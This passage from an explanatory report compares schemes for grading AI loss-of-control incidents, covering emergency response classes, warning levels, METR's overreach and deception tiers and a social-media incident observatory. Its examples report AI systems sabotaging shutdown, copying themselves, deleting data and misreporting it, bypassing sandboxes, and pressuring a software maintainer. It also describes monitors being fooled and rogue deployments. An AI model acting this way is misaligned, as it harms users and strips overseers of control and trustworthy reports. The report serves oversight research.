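A government might fall back on general emergency powers or voluntary help. Perez describes how antivirus companies, domain registries and internet service providers worked together to contain the Conficker worm, which began spreading in 2008, though no one could compel them to take part. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order developers to suspend or shut down their systems after certain incidents. It has not become law, and the orders would not apply to companies that only supply computing power.

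### Eight situations in two matrices

Gruetzemacher matches responses to incidents using one two-by-two matrix for accidental loss of control and another for adversarial loss. Both have entrenchment (how deeply the AI is embedded in infrastructure) as one axis. The other axis is speed and coupling (how directly a failure in one system affects the others) for accidental loss, and strategic capability for adversarial loss.

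| | Low entrenchment | High entrenchment |
|---|---|---|
| **Accidental: low speed and coupling** | Sub-LOC: oversight has weakened, but an easy path back to full control remains | Slow capture: people lose control over years as they come to depend on AI and lose their own skills |
| **Accidental: high speed and coupling** | Cascade event: a failure or feedback loop spreads among AI systems faster than people can follow | Emergent autonomous dynamics: embedded systems begin to reinforce each other's behaviour across several kinds of infrastructure |
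| **Adversarial: low capability** | Nuisance rogue: a system resists control but is not hard to contain | Swarm: many replicating agents, each of modest ability, are hard to eradicate because they are so widespread |
| **Adversarial: high capability** | Self-exfiltration window: a system has recently become independent but still relies on computers that people can identify | Rogue AI: a sophisticated, power-seeking system is deeply embedded and resists control |

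The engineer's deleted database tables are a clear case of sub-LOC. This class falls outside Gruetzemacher's definition, but responders can use it for incidents that don't require an emergency plan. The nuisance rogue is close to the boundary of that definition. It could do significant harm, but regaining control may not be extremely costly if it is easy to contain.

Slow capture fits the framework badly. Gruetzemacher classes it as an accident and prescribes a circuit breaker for accidents, but a process that takes a decade has no sudden spike to trip one. Disconnecting the AI would not help a hospital that no longer has the staff to work without it. The remedy would be to retrain people and gradually reduce the dependence, which is closer to long-term preparation than to emergency response.

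### A food shortage and an unauthorised copy

Suppose 300 supermarkets and food suppliers let AI agents place their orders. A false report of a port closure leads a few agents to order extra rice. Other agents treat the increase as evidence of a shortage and order more. Within an hour, the companies have committed to buying several months' supply and reserved most of the available lorries, so fresh food is stuck in warehouses. No agent has resisted anyone, and each has done roughly what its owner wanted.

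This is a cascade event, provided the companies still employ buyers who can take over. If all the agents use one ordering platform, it could suspend them automatically when orders reached five times the normal volume, which would be a Class 0 response. If that suspension worked within minutes, the companies could easily regain control, so the incident would arguably be only sub-LOC. If the same agents acted on the same false report but ran on separate systems in many data centres, with no shared platform, somebody might have to interrupt whole cloud regions or networks. The incident would be Class 1 if the damage justified that.

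Suppose engineers at an AI company discover that their most capable model has lied about its work and started an unauthorised copy of itself. They isolate the data centre and increase monitoring, which is a Class 0 response. Two days later, a cloud company abroad finds another copy. The system is highly capable but not yet widespread, so it is in the self-exfiltration window. Both countries' governments authorise a shutdown of the affected cloud regions and restrict network traffic between them. The incident is now Class 1, and the restrictions remain until investigators are confident they have dealt with every copy. Officials would consider Class 2 only if narrower measures had failed and the system was about to disempower humanity.

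The second case shows a weakness in responding to every adversary with deliberate escalation. Gruetzemacher describes the self-exfiltration window as narrow and urgent. If ministers spend a week deciding, the system may become entrenched, moving the incident into the "rogue AI" cell. He partly addresses this by urging developers to install internal circuit breakers as the earliest line of defence. He also says that, without significant regulation, developers are probably the only people who can keep a truly adversarial incident within Class 0. The first response to an adversary would therefore also have to be automatic, with authorised escalation if it failed.

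### Containment is not the end of the incident

A contained system may be dormant or only confined. Gruetzemacher warns that if officials lift the restrictions once a system is contained, they "essentially" reset the clock to where it was before containment. Similarly, shutting down a nuclear reactor does not by itself make it safe. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but their fuel kept producing heat, and three of the reactors melted down after the tsunami disabled their cooling.

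In the supermarket case, neutralization might be simple. Engineers could correct the false report, change how the agents interpret each other's orders, and restart them in what Gruetzemacher calls a "safe mode". For example, the agents might suggest orders for a few days without being able to place them. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) sets out similar conditions for restarting an AI system that acted faster than its overseers could intervene and caused losses. Its operators would first have to halt it, audit everything it did during that period, repair the harm and change the design.

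The unauthorised copy is much harder to neutralise. Investigators have to account for every instance, and good behaviour during containment is weak evidence of safety, because a system may behave well in order to be released. Gruetzemacher notes that leaving some restrictions in place indefinitely is one sure but extreme solution. Replacing the affected computers and networks would give almost as much confidence, but he doubts that anyone would do this unless the damage had been close to existential.

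The restrictions themselves do damage for as long as they last. A Class 1 shutdown that lasts a weekend is very different from one that lasts six months, but the class reflects only how severe the restrictions are. Anyone using the scale to compare incidents would also need to report how long the restrictions lasted.

Someone also has to decide when to return a system to service, and Perez found no instrument that specifies who may authorise this or what evidence they need. A recent case, though not a loss of control, shows how this can work without such a rule. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, after somebody had demonstrated a way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It restored access only after it had trained a filter that blocked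 the method and the government had validated the fix. Access returned in stages, finishing on July 1.

### How preparation changes the grade

Gruetzemacher uses "resilience" for two kinds of preparation. One is meant to move scenarios from the class where regaining control is impossible to the class where it is extremely costly. For example, manufacturers could build autonomous robots that stop working unless infrastructure under human control regularly renews their authorisation. Power companies could keep physical shutdown controls that no software can override. An AI system that depended on those robots and that electricity might still do terrible damage, but people would have a way to stop it. These measures rely on physical and mathematical limits, so nobody has to outwit a more intelligent opponent.

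The other kind of preparation makes containment less harmful. A country with food reserves, medical supplies and a plan for long power cuts can survive a shutdown that would devastate a less prepared one. Its leaders can also threaten a shutdown more credibly. Gruetzemacher thinks this could deter an AI system from trying to seize control, though deterrence doesn't prevent accidents.

A grade therefore describes the society as well as the AI system. The same model, behaving in the same way, could cause an unrecoverable loss of control in one decade and a costly but manageable one in the next. This is useful to emergency planners, who can try to improve the grade without waiting for AI developers to solve alignment. It is less useful for comparing models. If Class 1 incidents fell by half, the models might have become safer, or governments might have become better at stopping such incidents.

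Existing incidents suggest that much more could be done to prepare. Perez used two language models to code 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that nothing stopped the system in about 80% of them. Where a stop was possible but absent, cases involving agents or physical harm mostly lacked the technical capacity to stop the system, while cases of informational or economic harm mostly lacked the legal authority. Few of these incidents came close to a catastrophic loss of control, but they show that a way to stop the system is often missing even when the stakes are low.

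Preparation is much less certain to work against a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an optimistic RAND paper on protecting infrastructure from such a system. The post points out that success would also protect people from a terrorist or rogue state that controlled one. Gruetzemacher draws on the same RAND work, and his examples make the large assumption that systems secure today would withstand a superintelligent attacker. Anthropic has already limited access to one version of its most capable model, partly because the model is skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws.

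Classifying a loss of control as "costly" or "impossible" to reverse therefore requires a forecast. Nobody can confirm before an incident that a safeguard would hold, and a government that overestimates its defences will wrongly classify some scenarios as manageable.

### Whether the classes are circular

A Class 1 incident is one that merits significant restrictions on infrastructure. The classification doesn't help an official decide whether to impose those restrictions, because assigning it already requires judging that they are merited.

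Hospital triage has a similar structure but avoids the problem. The most urgent category is for patients who need immediate treatment, but the nurse assigns it by checking breathing, pulse and consciousness, which do not depend on the treatment. Gruetzemacher's matrices are a start, since speed, capability and entrenchment are all facts about the incident. However, he leaves detection and verification to future work, so responders have no comparable signs to check.

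His best answer to the circularity is a damage threshold. He proposes that the harm needed to justify a class of measures should be of the same order of magnitude as the harm those measures would cause. If shutting down several cloud regions would cost $20 billion, for example, the incident should threaten damage on at least that scale. In principle, officials could estimate the two figures separately and compare them to determine the class.

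The comparison should use the damage the measure would prevent, which may differ greatly from the damage so far. Gruetzemacher writes about acting when societal damage exceeds the threshold. Taken literally, that would mean waiting for a fast-growing incident to do $20 billion of harm before responding. It would also justify an expensive shutdown after an incident had already ended.

Even with a threshold, the class reflects both how much harm an incident threatens and how hard it is to stop. The untraceable copy that only pays its own bills would merit no restrictions on infrastructure, so it would be Class 0, although no Class 0 measure could stop it. A low class therefore does not mean that control would be easy to regain. The classification is still sensible for a government deciding what to do, since blacking out a region to remove a harmless program would be absurd.

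### The price of a false alarm

A Class 2 response could be one of the worst disasters in history. Gruetzemacher expects it to disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. He would therefore reserve it for cases where humanity is about to be disempowered, and require extremely high confidence and approval at the highest political level.

A simple calculation shows why confidence matters. Let *C* be the harm that a measure causes, *D* the further harm that it would prevent if the alarm is real, and *p* the probability that the alarm is real. On average, the measure does more good than harm when

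*p* × *D* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / *D*.

If shutting down cloud regions costs $20 billion and would prevent $100 billion of damage, it is worthwhile when the alarm has more than a 20% chance of being real. If better preparation halves the cost of the shutdown, the chance only has to exceed 10%, so officials can act on weaker evidence. But if the threatened damage equals the cost of the measure, as Gruetzemacher's threshold would permit, then by this calculation acting is never better than waiting, even when the alarm is certain, so his threshold should be read as a minimum.

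If a Class 2 shutdown would kill 100 million people and a real rogue AI would kill all eight billion, the same formula would justify the shutdown at a 1.25% probability that the threat is real. But at that probability, almost 99 out of 100 such alarms would be false, and responding to each false one would kill 100 million people for nothing. Gruetzemacher instead demands extremely high confidence, which means accepting some risk of acting too late. He concedes that officials are unlikely to reach such confidence quickly, and suggests that Class 2 may therefore be more reasonable as a last resort.

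He generally rules out automatic triggers at this level because of false positives, but he allows a breaker with an extreme threshold, which might be the only option left if an AI system had already damaged people's ability to order a shutdown. That exception conflicts with the rule that breakers should disconnect when they fail, because a broken Class 2 breaker could black out a continent, a far worse result than the afternoon's market closure caused by a broken trading halt.

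*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the usual argument for an off switch assumes people can interrupt the danger without creating a greater one. Perez explains that abruptly stopping a chemical plant can cause the toxic gas release that operators want to prevent, so they shut it down in a fixed sequence. A power grid or a hospital network would need a similar plan. California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether shutting down a model could disrupt critical infrastructure.

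### When nobody knows whether the AI is an adversary

Circuit breakers and escalation suit different kinds of incident, but responders may have to choose before they know which kind they face. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that telling them apart during detection is very important and that his framework does not explain how to do it. This could be hard, since his matrices describe emergent autonomous dynamics as resembling adversarial action, even though no system involved has a strategy.

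RAND, an American research organisation, has tested a similar problem in crisis exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on one scenario played by four groups, which included current and former US officials. The players, acting as the president's senior security advisers, learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, but not who was responsible. They learned only in the second round that uncontrolled AI agents had carried it out. RAND has also studied emergency planning for loss of control in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025).

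The players' preferred responses depended on whom they suspected, and some were incompatible. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for a military confrontation. If a rogue AI had attacked, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. They asked for a way to tell an accidental attack from an intentional one, and for better estimates of how emergency measures would affect society. The four exercises suggest that officials would find it hard to choose a plan without knowing the cause, although exercises with invented facts cannot show what a real government would do.

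The players also identified "no-regret" measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Responders can start with these before anyone has classified the incident, as long as the measures are limited enough that a mistake would be tolerable.

Deciding when to reset is harder. Responders who mistake an adversary for an accident may restore its access within hours, and the opposite mistake keeps useful systems offline longer than necessary. In most Class 0 incidents the unnecessary downtime does much less harm, so a breaker should trip automatically but stay open until somebody has established the cause. In a Class 1 incident, hospitals and food suppliers may depend on the disconnected networks, so each extra day of investigation could lead to deaths.

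## The Institute for Security and Technology's warning levels, 0 to 5

Gruetzemacher leaves the detection of a loss of control to future work, but *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) begins with it. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly work with the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, and published their scale in February 2026 to help policymakers anticipate a loss of control. They define loss of control as a hypothetical state in which an AI system has strayed so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the unwanted results.

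The scale runs from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (emergency). The paper refers to five levels but lists six. It draws on four closed meetings in 2025 with AI companies, researchers and policy experts, as well as interviews and two simulated crises.

### A method from the Cold War

The warning levels are based on a method called indications and warning, which US analysts developed after the Second World War to anticipate events such as missile launches and troop deployments. An indicator is a behaviour that would be worrying if seen, and an indication is documented evidence of it. For example, tanks gathering near a border would be an indicator, and a satellite photograph of them an indication. Analysts list the indicators beforehand so that they know what to look for and officials can prepare a response before the evidence arrives.

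Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose seven indicators for AI and describe eleven sets of cases in which they believe these behaviours have already appeared:

| Indicator | What to watch for | Example from the eleven sets |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursuing goals that conflict with people's intentions while appearing to comply | In an experiment, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rewrote its new instructions to keep its existing goals |
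| Manipulation | Singling out and exploiting vulnerable users or poorly supervised settings | Models in a study learned to target the 2% of users who were vulnerable and behave well with the rest |
| Deception | Systematically creating false beliefs, by misstatement or omission | In a test, GPT-4 told a hired worker that it had a vision impairment, so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it |
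| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Seeking access, permissions, tools or human help beyond what people have allowed | None |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing a goal that matched the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere | A game-playing agent learned to run to the right, where the coin had always been, and ignored coins in the middle |
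| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually losing alignment over time in use | A study found that ChatGPT's behaviour changed over several months |

The evidence is uneven. Most of it comes from experiments, and the drift example is weak because the study compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's models. It showed that updates can change a model's behaviour, not that a model can lose its alignment through use. The institute's paper states that all seven indicators have appeared across experiments, academic research and real use, but it classifies none of the eleven sets as unauthorised resource acquisition. One set arguably belongs there, since it includes models copying themselves to what they believed were external servers.

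The military comparison is also limited because several of the AI indicators are defined partly by intent. An analyst can count tanks without knowing what the general intends, but to record an indication of scheming, the analyst must first decide that the system was hiding its real goal.

Replit's coding agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database, and how to classify the incident depends heavily on this judgement. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count it as deception, self-preservation and scheming because the agent made a false claim about the rollback and, by their account, created over 4,000 fake user records to mask the deletion. But the false claim may have been only a mistake. Some of the signs they suggest looking for are easier to verify, such as unexpected network connections, unusual requests for permissions and unlogged changes to a model.

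### From the laboratory to an emergency

The authors turn the indications into a rating with the following criteria, which the table sorts by what they measure:

| Level | Where and how often | Behaviour | Harm and failed correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, Baseline | No indications in research, testing or real use | | |
| 1, Low | Only in research or controlled evaluations | | |
| 2, Medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings of the same indicator | Sporadic, such as rare edge cases | |
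| 3, High | Multiple incidents in real use, with consistent patterns across deployments | Two or more indicators in the same system or context; behaviour that used to be sporadic becomes more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated | |
| 4, Severe | Widespread incidents in real use | Three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; systems able to operate outside their intended limits and actively undermining safety mechanisms | Measurable harm |
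| 5, Emergency | | A system has operated autonomously in pursuit of misaligned goals | Control mechanisms, including containment, are fundamentally compromised; correction fails; harm occurs at scale and spreads through connected systems |

Levels 1 and 2 depend on where the behaviour appears. If models resist shutdown only in experiments, the level is 1, and a case in a real company's systems raises it to 2. The rating then rises as incidents become more common and several indicators appear together. Harm becomes a criterion at Level 4, and Level 5 also requires that people have tried and failed to correct the problem.

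Under the Institute's definition, the lower levels describe warning signs, not loss of control itself. They make finer distinctions than Apollo Research's single category of deviation, which helps people identify small events that might lead to worse ones.

### What counts as irreversible

The original figure also has a line between Levels 3 and 4, separating reversible from irreversible loss of control. Above it, according to the caption, "systems cannot be restored to safe states without destructive measures". Below it, timely intervention through established safety mechanisms can still prevent escalation. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma explained that the step between Levels 3 and 4 depends on whether people could, in theory, reverse the situation.

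"Irreversible" is too strong a word for what the caption describes. If destroying a data centre would restore control, then regaining it is "extremely costly" in Gruetzemacher's terms, not "impossible". Verma herself was more cautious than the caption, saying that at Level 4 the ability to change course "may start to break down".

The Level 4 criteria do not test for reversibility either. Concealment and measurable harm may make recovery harder, but neither shows that it has become impossible or even expensive. An agent could hide an accounting error, cost a company $500 and then shut down at the first command. An assessor would need to know what it would take to restore the system to decide which side of the line a case belongs on, and the criteria don't cover that until Level 5.

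### Rating the world instead of one incident

Each of Apollo Research's three degrees "captures events" of a certain kind, so an assessor can grade incidents one at a time. The institute's levels are mainly meant to describe the overall situation. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues compare them to the UK's terrorism threat levels, the US military's DEFCON readiness levels and the World Health Organization's pandemic phases.

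A dramatic event need not change a rating of this kind. The British government kept its terrorism threat level at "severe" after an attacker killed five people in Westminster in March 2017. It raised the level to "critical" after the Manchester Arena bombing two months later, because the bomber might have had accomplices still at large, which increased the danger of another attack.

The hypothetical trading agent that loses $10 billion counts as a bounded loss of control on Apollo's scale, but it could be an isolated incident at Level 2 on the institute's. If 500 shopping agents at different companies each made an unauthorised $30 purchase, the total cost would be $15,000 and every case would be a deviation on Apollo's scale. But the world could be at Level 3 on the institute's scale, because the same behaviour had appeared across many deployments. Tkeshelashvili (2026) writes in *Something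 Mysterious Is Happening* that the indicators could signal progress towards loss of control "if observed consistently".

This is a sensible way to look for early warnings, since a pattern is better evidence of a common cause than one expensive accident. But the scale does not specify how many incidents make a pattern, or over what period. It also uses counts instead of rates. If companies deployed ten times as many agents and each agent became half as likely to fail, there would be five times as many incidents, and the rating could rise even though the agents had improved. The scale also does not specify when old cases stop counting, so it is unclear how the rating could fall.

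In February, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues declined to say which level the world had reached. Their evidence points to at least Level 2, because the Replit deletion happened in real use. The institute gave the same rating to the agent break-ins of summer 2026 in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026).

The top two levels, though, can depend on one incident rather than the state of the whole world. One Level 4 criterion is that three indicators appear "in a single case", and Level 5 could apply to one system that had escaped control and caused cascading harm. An assessor therefore starts by looking for patterns across many incidents but may end up grading only one of them.

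### The cyber scale behind the colours

The authors also name the US Cyber Incident Severity Schema as a useful reference. The US government adopted it in 2016 so that its agencies would describe the severity of computer security incidents in the same way. A former official writing for the Council on Foreign Relations explained that it was an internal tool for informing senior officials quickly, not a public alert system.

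Most of its levels rest on how likely an incident is to affect public health or safety, national or economic security, foreign relations, civil liberties or public confidence. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* defines them as follows (CISA is the US government's cybersecurity agency):

| Level | Expected effect on these interests |
|---|---|
| 0, Baseline | None: the event is unsubstantiated or inconsequential |
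| 1, Low | Unlikely to affect them |
| 2, Medium | May affect them |
| 3, High | Likely to have a demonstrable impact |
| 4, Severe | Likely to have a significant impact |
| 5, Emergency | Imminent threat to wide-scale critical infrastructure services, national government or American lives |

According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2016), incidents at Level 3 or above are "significant" and activate a presidential directive's procedures for coordinating the federal response. The Justice Department, acting through the FBI, leads the investigation. The Department of Homeland Security helps victims protect their systems, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates intelligence.

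Agencies can also form a joint group to run the response, but a Level 3 rating does not create one automatically. The White House directive, *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), requires a group if senior national security officials order one, at least two of the relevant agencies request one, or the incident affects certain operators of especially important infrastructure.

The institute's scale has almost the same names and colours as the cyber schema, from a white baseline to a black emergency, but it attaches no such duties to its levels. Verma said the levels could help policymakers decide when to intervene. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe them as "clear thresholds for escalated response", but do not specify who should set the level, whom that person should inform or what anyone must do when it changes. They left practical measures for later publications.

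Both scales have a dividing line, but for different purposes. The cyber schema's dashed line separates incidents that private companies generally handle themselves from those that involve federal agencies, according to the National Law Review. The AI scale's line is one level higher and concerns whether people can still reverse the situation. The shared labels could easily mislead an official who knows the cyber schema. In that schema, "High" means that a single incident is likely to do demonstrable harm, but on the AI scale it can mean that a pattern has emerged without harming anybody.

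*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would have federal agencies set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, as is done with nuclear hazard categories and biosafety levels. The hazards would include loss of control. The levels would grade the danger of a model, however, so the government would still need a way to monitor incidents.

### One deleted database, three levels

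If a rating triggered legal duties, companies would have good reason to dispute it, and the current wording would make that easy. Some of the criteria for each level are joined by "and/or" and others are separated by semicolons, and the scale doesn't specify how many a case has to meet.

The Replit deletion fits Level 2 as an isolated incident in real use. It also fits Level 3, because the authors found more than one indicator in the same system. It meets three of the four conditions in the first part of Level 4: the authors found three indicators, they believe the agent concealed what it had done, and the data loss was a measurable harm. It fails only the requirement that incidents be widespread.

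If any single criterion is enough, this one case puts the world at Level 4, on the irreversible side of the line, even though Lemkin restored the data himself. The scale has no minimum for "measurable harm", so OpenAI's Operator agent would also have reached Level 4 when it spent $31.43 on eggs. If a level instead requires all of its criteria, an AI system could deceive its developer, copy itself to untraceable servers and do serious damage, and the world would still not reach Level 4 until such incidents became widespread.

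A more careful reading could treat the semicolons as "and", and "and/or" as a choice between groups of conditions. The Replit case would then fail the first group for Level 4. The second group requires systems that can operate outside their intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms. Readers could disagree about whether ignoring a code freeze and misleading the user about a rollback meets that description.

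Levels 1 and 2 also overlap. If two laboratories independently observe models resisting shutdown, the evidence comes only from research, which is Level 1, but it also includes several findings of the same indicator, which is Level 2.

The cyber schema has also had trouble with vague criteria. In *Categorizing and Assessing the Severity of Disruptive Cyber Events* (2019), researchers at the University of Maryland wrote that the presidential directive provided no standard method for ranking incidents, and warned that ad hoc judgements would cause confusion when officials needed to act quickly.

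CISA has a more systematic method for individual cases. Under its *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, analysts assess eight attributes, including the effect on services, the information lost and recoverability, and calculate a severity score that corresponds to the schema's levels. Recoverability has four grades, from "regular", where an organisation can predict how long recovery will take with its existing resources, to "not recoverable". Sensitive data published online is not recoverable, for example, but the leak may still be a minor incident for the country.

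The AI scale would be clearer if it separated its measures in the same way. An assessor could then describe the Replit case as isolated, with three suspected indicators, little harm and an easy recovery. A single level combines frequency, behaviour and harm, so someone who hears only "Level 4" cannot tell whether there have been thousands of small incidents or one very alarming incident.

### What the levels can miss

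Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge three limitations. Future AI systems may escape control in unforeseen ways, so the list of indicators may be incomplete. Companies may already have deployed the systems involved at scale by Level 4. And because AI systems can act faster than people, there may be too little time to contain them after detection at the highest levels.

The second limitation is particularly serious because, if the world reaches Level 4 only after incidents have become widespread, the easy opportunities to intervene will already have passed. To be useful as a warning, the scale has to prompt action at Level 2 or 3, when the evidence is weaker and shutting systems down is harder to justify.

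The rating also depends on how closely people monitor AI systems. A system that hides its behaviour leaves no indication to record, so a low level may reflect either safe AI or poor monitoring. Better monitoring could raise the level even if the systems had not changed. The authors expect detection to be hardest in poor or unstable countries, which often lack the resources for continuous testing. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with AI's capabilities.

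Passive loss of control is even harder to detect with this method. The paper acknowledges the danger, but all seven indicators describe the behaviour of AI systems, and none measures how dependent people have become. A hospital whose doctors could no longer work without AI would produce no indication as long as its AI systems behaved as intended.

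## Grading what the AI did: METR's tiers and the Loss of Control Observatory's scores

METR's tiers and the Loss of Control Observatory's scores focus on what an AI system did, while the Institute for Security and Technology's levels combine conduct with other measures. An agent that breaks out of a test environment without damaging anything can rate high on a scale of conduct, but it rates very low on Apollo Research's scale, which grades outcomes.

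### Overreach and deception

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is an online catalogue of cases in which AI agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, compiled it for its Frontier Risk Report, which assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally in early 2026. The catalogue held 44 incidents in June 2026, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* still gave that number after the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR later examined the break-in in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

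Each incident gets separate scores for overreach and deception. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope. Examples in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) include breaking out of a sandbox (a restricted environment meant to isolate the agent), getting around safeguards and using resources it wasn't meant to have. Deception covers the steps the agent took to avoid detection or hide what it had done, such as lying to the user, discouraging people from checking a false statement or choosing an approach because it was less likely to be caught.

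Both axes have four tiers, which METR ties to how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. The tiers run from staying within the bounds of the task, through subverting routine security or monitoring, to resisting an active human investigation or an attempt to shut the agent down.

Suppose a company asks two agents to speed up a program without using the internet. One fails and falsely reports success. It rates low on overreach because it stayed within its task, but it was deceptive. The other gets around the network restriction, finds a solution online and openly describes what it did, so it rates higher on overreach and low on deception. Neither has done any measurable damage, and both would count as trivial deviations on Apollo's scale.

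The oversight in these tiers is hypothetical. A lie that a glance at the log would have exposed gets a low grade for deception, even if nobody looked and the user believed it for months. This is sensible because the grade then depends on what the agent did and not on whether the user happened to check, but a low grade doesn't mean that anybody noticed the lie.

In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent showed elements of both overreach and deception. In 5, it took active steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. The agent never effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its transcripts or other logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case if companies had applied it.

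That last condition matters because the quality of the monitoring companies use varies. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI to test the software that monitors its agents, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. The most advanced models reason in written language when a task is hard, which gives a monitor the equivalent of those notes. METR therefore thinks current models would find it very hard to do what its researcher did.

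### Minimal and robust rogue deployments

METR's tiers are easier to interpret when compared with a dangerous outcome. METR uses a rogue deployment, in which AI agents run without the knowledge or permission of the people responsible for them. A rogue deployment is minimal if it gets started, and robust if it would also survive a high-priority effort by the company to shut it down.

METR marks the incidents in its catalogue that were nearly as severe as the actions needed to set up a minimal rogue deployment. Its Frontier Risk Report concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start such a deployment. It also concluded that they could not have hidden one of significant scale from an active investigation, and that they appeared far from able to make one robust.

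A rogue deployment and a robust one differ roughly in how hard it is to regain control. If a company can end a rogue deployment as soon as it finds out, regaining control is easy, and the incident might fit Gruetzemacher's "nuisance rogue". A robust deployment could meet his definition of loss of control because stopping it would be extremely costly. METR's comparison therefore connects an agent's conduct with the outcomes that other scales grade, even when the incident had no serious outcome.

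The comparison is about difficulty, though, not the agents' aims. An agent that bypasses a network restriction to look up an answer has shown a skill that a rogue deployment would need, but no interest in running one. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached to complete them or appear to complete them, but it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power.

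These conclusions also describe the models of February and March 2026. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. Developers have since released considerably stronger models, so the 44 incidents are weak evidence of what those models could do.

### From three million posts to 698 incidents

METR's catalogue consists mostly of tests and company disclosures. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's Loss of Control Observatory looks for evidence from ordinary users. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the prototype, which the UK government's AI Security Institute funded. The prototype searches X for screenshots and shared chat links in which people document an AI system misbehaving.

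The search looked for posts that mentioned AI, included an image or a chat link, and contained either a word related to scheming or an expression of shock or fear. It returned 3,391,950 posts from between October 12, 2025 and March 12, 2026. A cheap language model, instructed to keep borderline posts, removed 94.6% of them as clearly irrelevant. The paper's abstract calls the remaining 183,420 "transcripts", but at this stage they were only posts that had passed a lenient filter.

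A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read each post with its images and scored it from 0 to 9. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more. After removing duplicates, the team had 698 incidents. For example, 112 posts about one agent that deleted a user's emails counted as a single incident.

The team did not remove every duplicate. Software had wrongly merged five posts about Replit, and the team separated them by hand into five incidents. But by the paper's own description, two of the five concern the deletion of Lemkin's database, which held 1,200 executives' records, two concern a later case in which Replit's agent wiped a codebase, and the fifth is a round-up of several agents' mistakes. The database deletion happened in July 2025, before the collection period began, which shows that the dataset dates incidents by when the posts appeared. A few errors like these hardly affect a total of 698.

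### What a score out of 9 measures

A reader could easily take the score for a measure of how bad the behaviour was. It is mainly a measure of how good the evidence is:

| Score | What the post contains | Incidents, October to March |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing relevant | Not counted |
| 1 | A plain error, a misunderstanding or deliberate misuse by the user | Not counted |
| 2 | A claim with no supporting evidence | Not counted |
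| 3 | Some evidence, but an innocent explanation is at least as plausible | Not counted |
| 4 | Unusual behaviour with evidence, but the evidence is incomplete or other explanations remain plausible | Not counted |
| 5 | Clear evidence that makes scheming or something similar the likelier explanation, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour minor or the source doubtful | 516 |
| 6 | Strong evidence of behaviour that is limited in scope, such as one unexpected action | 152 |
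| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence of misaligned action over several steps, or of notable concealment | 29 |
| 8 | As for 7, but more severe, more clearly strategic, or both misaligned and covert | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious behaviour that is clearly strategic and clearly covert | 0 |

Scores up to 5 depend mostly on how convincing the post is. Scores of 6 and above also require worse behaviour. Under the grader's instructions, a well-documented minor incident should score higher than a dramatic claim without evidence. Shaffer Shane and colleagues designed the score for choosing which reports to investigate, and the rule is a good one for that purpose. They warn against using the score as an absolute measure of severity. A post about an agent doing something appalling could score 2 because the user didn't include a screenshot.

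The 698 incidents also include more than scheming, which the paper defines as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. The paper counts an incident as "scheming-related" if the post shows either misalignment or covertness, so an agent that openly ignores an order to stop can qualify. The Observatory's name describes these incidents as losses of control, a much broader use of the term than Apollo Research's or Gruetzemacher's.

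In the one incident that scored 8, an agent submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used software library. Scott Shambaugh, the volunteer who maintained the library, rejected the change. The agent then wrote and published a blog post accusing him of gatekeeping and prejudice. The agent's owner later shared its standing instructions, which did not explicitly call for anything like this.

On METR's axes this would presumably be clear overreach with less deception, since the attack was public. According to some posts, however, the agent also resubmitted its code under a different persona. On Apollo's scale it would be a deviation. Shaffer Shane and colleagues consider it worrying because the agent took several steps to pressure a person into giving up control over software that many others rely on.

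### A separate scale for harm

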